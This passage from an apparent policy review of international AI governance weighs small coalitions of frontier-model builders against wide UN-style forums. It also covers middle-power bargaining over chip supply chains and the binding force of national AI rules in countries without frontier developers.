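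Smaller builders would face large restrictions. South Korea's A.X K2 and Switzerland's Apertus each used more than 10^24 FLOP, so neither country could train another model with that much compute, even though neither would have a vote at first. India's Sarvam would need permission to repeat its largest training run.

Scher and colleagues also accept that two countries aren't enough. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. They would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and use economic sanctions as a last resort.

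Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would restrict the inner group to American allies. A US-led partnership would train the largest models and get first access to the most advanced chips. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, give a more general reason to start with a small group. They argue that countries with shared economic and security interests can cooperate most deeply, while a broader group has less in common. The UN's record gives this argument some support, since the UN took eight months to set up two bodies that have no power to issue binding orders.

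But a small group doesn't always produce a stronger text, as the ten leaders' vague declaration in Seoul shows.

Those who favour wide forums reply that rules have to work in countries that don't build the models. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) presents this as perhaps the strongest argument for including those countries. Dangerous actors can move or hide their location, so a regime with gaps may only push them elsewhere. Malaysia, for example, hosts a large number of advanced chips, and its government struggles to identify who uses them. An agreement between the United States and China to track chips would need Malaysia's help from the start.

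Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD and G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN has the legitimacy that comes from including every state. They argue that rules made by smaller groups would reflect the interests of the few countries and companies in them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly calls for countries to be represented in decisions. It proposes assessing each country's participation and linking the results to that country's international reputation.

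Excluded countries may also have different worries. Okolo and Raji write that the African Union's AI strategy covers environmental damage, unequal access to AI and the loss of local knowledge and culture. A group focused on biological weapons and loss of control could easily leave out these issues.

Excluding countries can also drive them towards a rival group. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* warned that if Western countries left poorer ones out, other powers would fill the gap. At the time, China had recently announced an AI study group within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China has since founded WAICO, and at least 22 of its members had joined none of the earlier initiatives. The warning looks sound, although China might have founded WAICO anyway.

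A wide forum can supervise frontier developers only if it includes the governments that have authority over them. A small group, in turn, needs wider participation because it can't stop dangerous projects in countries that ignore its rules.

### Small groups inside wide forums

Several proposals try to combine the two. Kerry and colleagues suggest starting with a core group and expanding in "concentric circles", with different groups for different problems. On military AI, for example, they think the United States and China have to agree before other countries can.

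Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the Geneva meeting produced a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Groups of willing countries could share computing power or agree on standards for watermarking and detecting deepfakes, then offer the results to everyone else. Costa Rica proposed a modest first step for 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages.

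A developer in a small country could then test a model once and use the results in several markets. Chatham House says that none of this could bind the United States or China. It also warns that the next Secretary-General may give the work lower priority.

Aneja and Gupta want regional meetings that have their own funding and a lasting say over the Dialogue's priorities, and are connected to a central UN meeting. Camelli and de Mooij propose that the Scientific Panel and national regulators develop a common way to test frontier models, as an annex to a wider UN agreement. That agreement would also cover access to computing power and data, which would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to take part.

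The annex seems the better option for testing, because it leaves technical work to people who can do it while giving other governments a say in the whole agreement. It would need political support that the UN doesn't yet have. The General Assembly created the Dialogue for discussion, and governments have already retreated from the declaration in the July draft.

### Whether middle powers gain weight by acting together

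Alanoca and Okolo report that India's government presented the New Delhi summit as a chance for "middle powers" to reshape AI. The term usually means countries such as Canada, India and South Korea that have influence but no frontier developer.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that complete independence in AI is out of reach, but that these countries can gain influence by forming small partnerships around what each does well. In the blog *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests a tougher approach, in which middle powers pool their control over scarce parts of the AI supply chain to bargain for access to frontier models. South Korea's memory chips and the Netherlands' chip-making equipment are obvious candidates.

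Spending alone won't give these countries that kind of influence. In *Middle power AI agency*, Brookings expects five large American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier programme would be about half a percent of that. Brookings concludes that no coalition could match American spending, but scattered national projects are unlikely to achieve much either. It suggests focusing joint efforts on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost.

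Others doubt such a coalition would last. *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (Dye, 2026) argues from history that middle powers lack a shared ideology to hold them together. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, sees promise in pooling efforts on frontier models but told the podcast host Reed in June 2026 that it probably won't happen.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, advise middle powers to compete instead at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. Adoption could make these countries richer, but it would also make them more dependent on foreign developers unless they had something to bargain with.

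Poorer countries may find it hard to unite because their capabilities differ. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) find that these differences are large and that Pacific and Caribbean island states form a group of their own, so a coalition that helps India or Brazil may not help Fiji.

So far, the supply-chain strategy is more promising than a general alliance. It needs only a few members, and each already has something that American companies want. But these countries depend on the United States for chips or security, so using that leverage would be risky for them.

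### From influence on texts to influence on developers

A government can get all the wording it wants into a voluntary declaration without changing how companies train or test their models. National law is a more direct way to change this, but few countries have used it.

Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Most duties fell on organisations that use AI.

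According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht thinks this is about as much as these countries can expect. He argues that the United States won't let foreigners control its AI industry, and that middle powers should therefore concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders.

Even the EU's influence abroad is disputed in the research that Schwab and colleagues review. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documents. The other is that companies that sign the EU's code of practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

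If the second view is right, a country with a large market can influence developers without building frontier models. Countries with smaller markets have less to offer developers, but some are still trying to influence them. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the sample. If those duties become law, developers will have to decide whether to comply or leave those markets.
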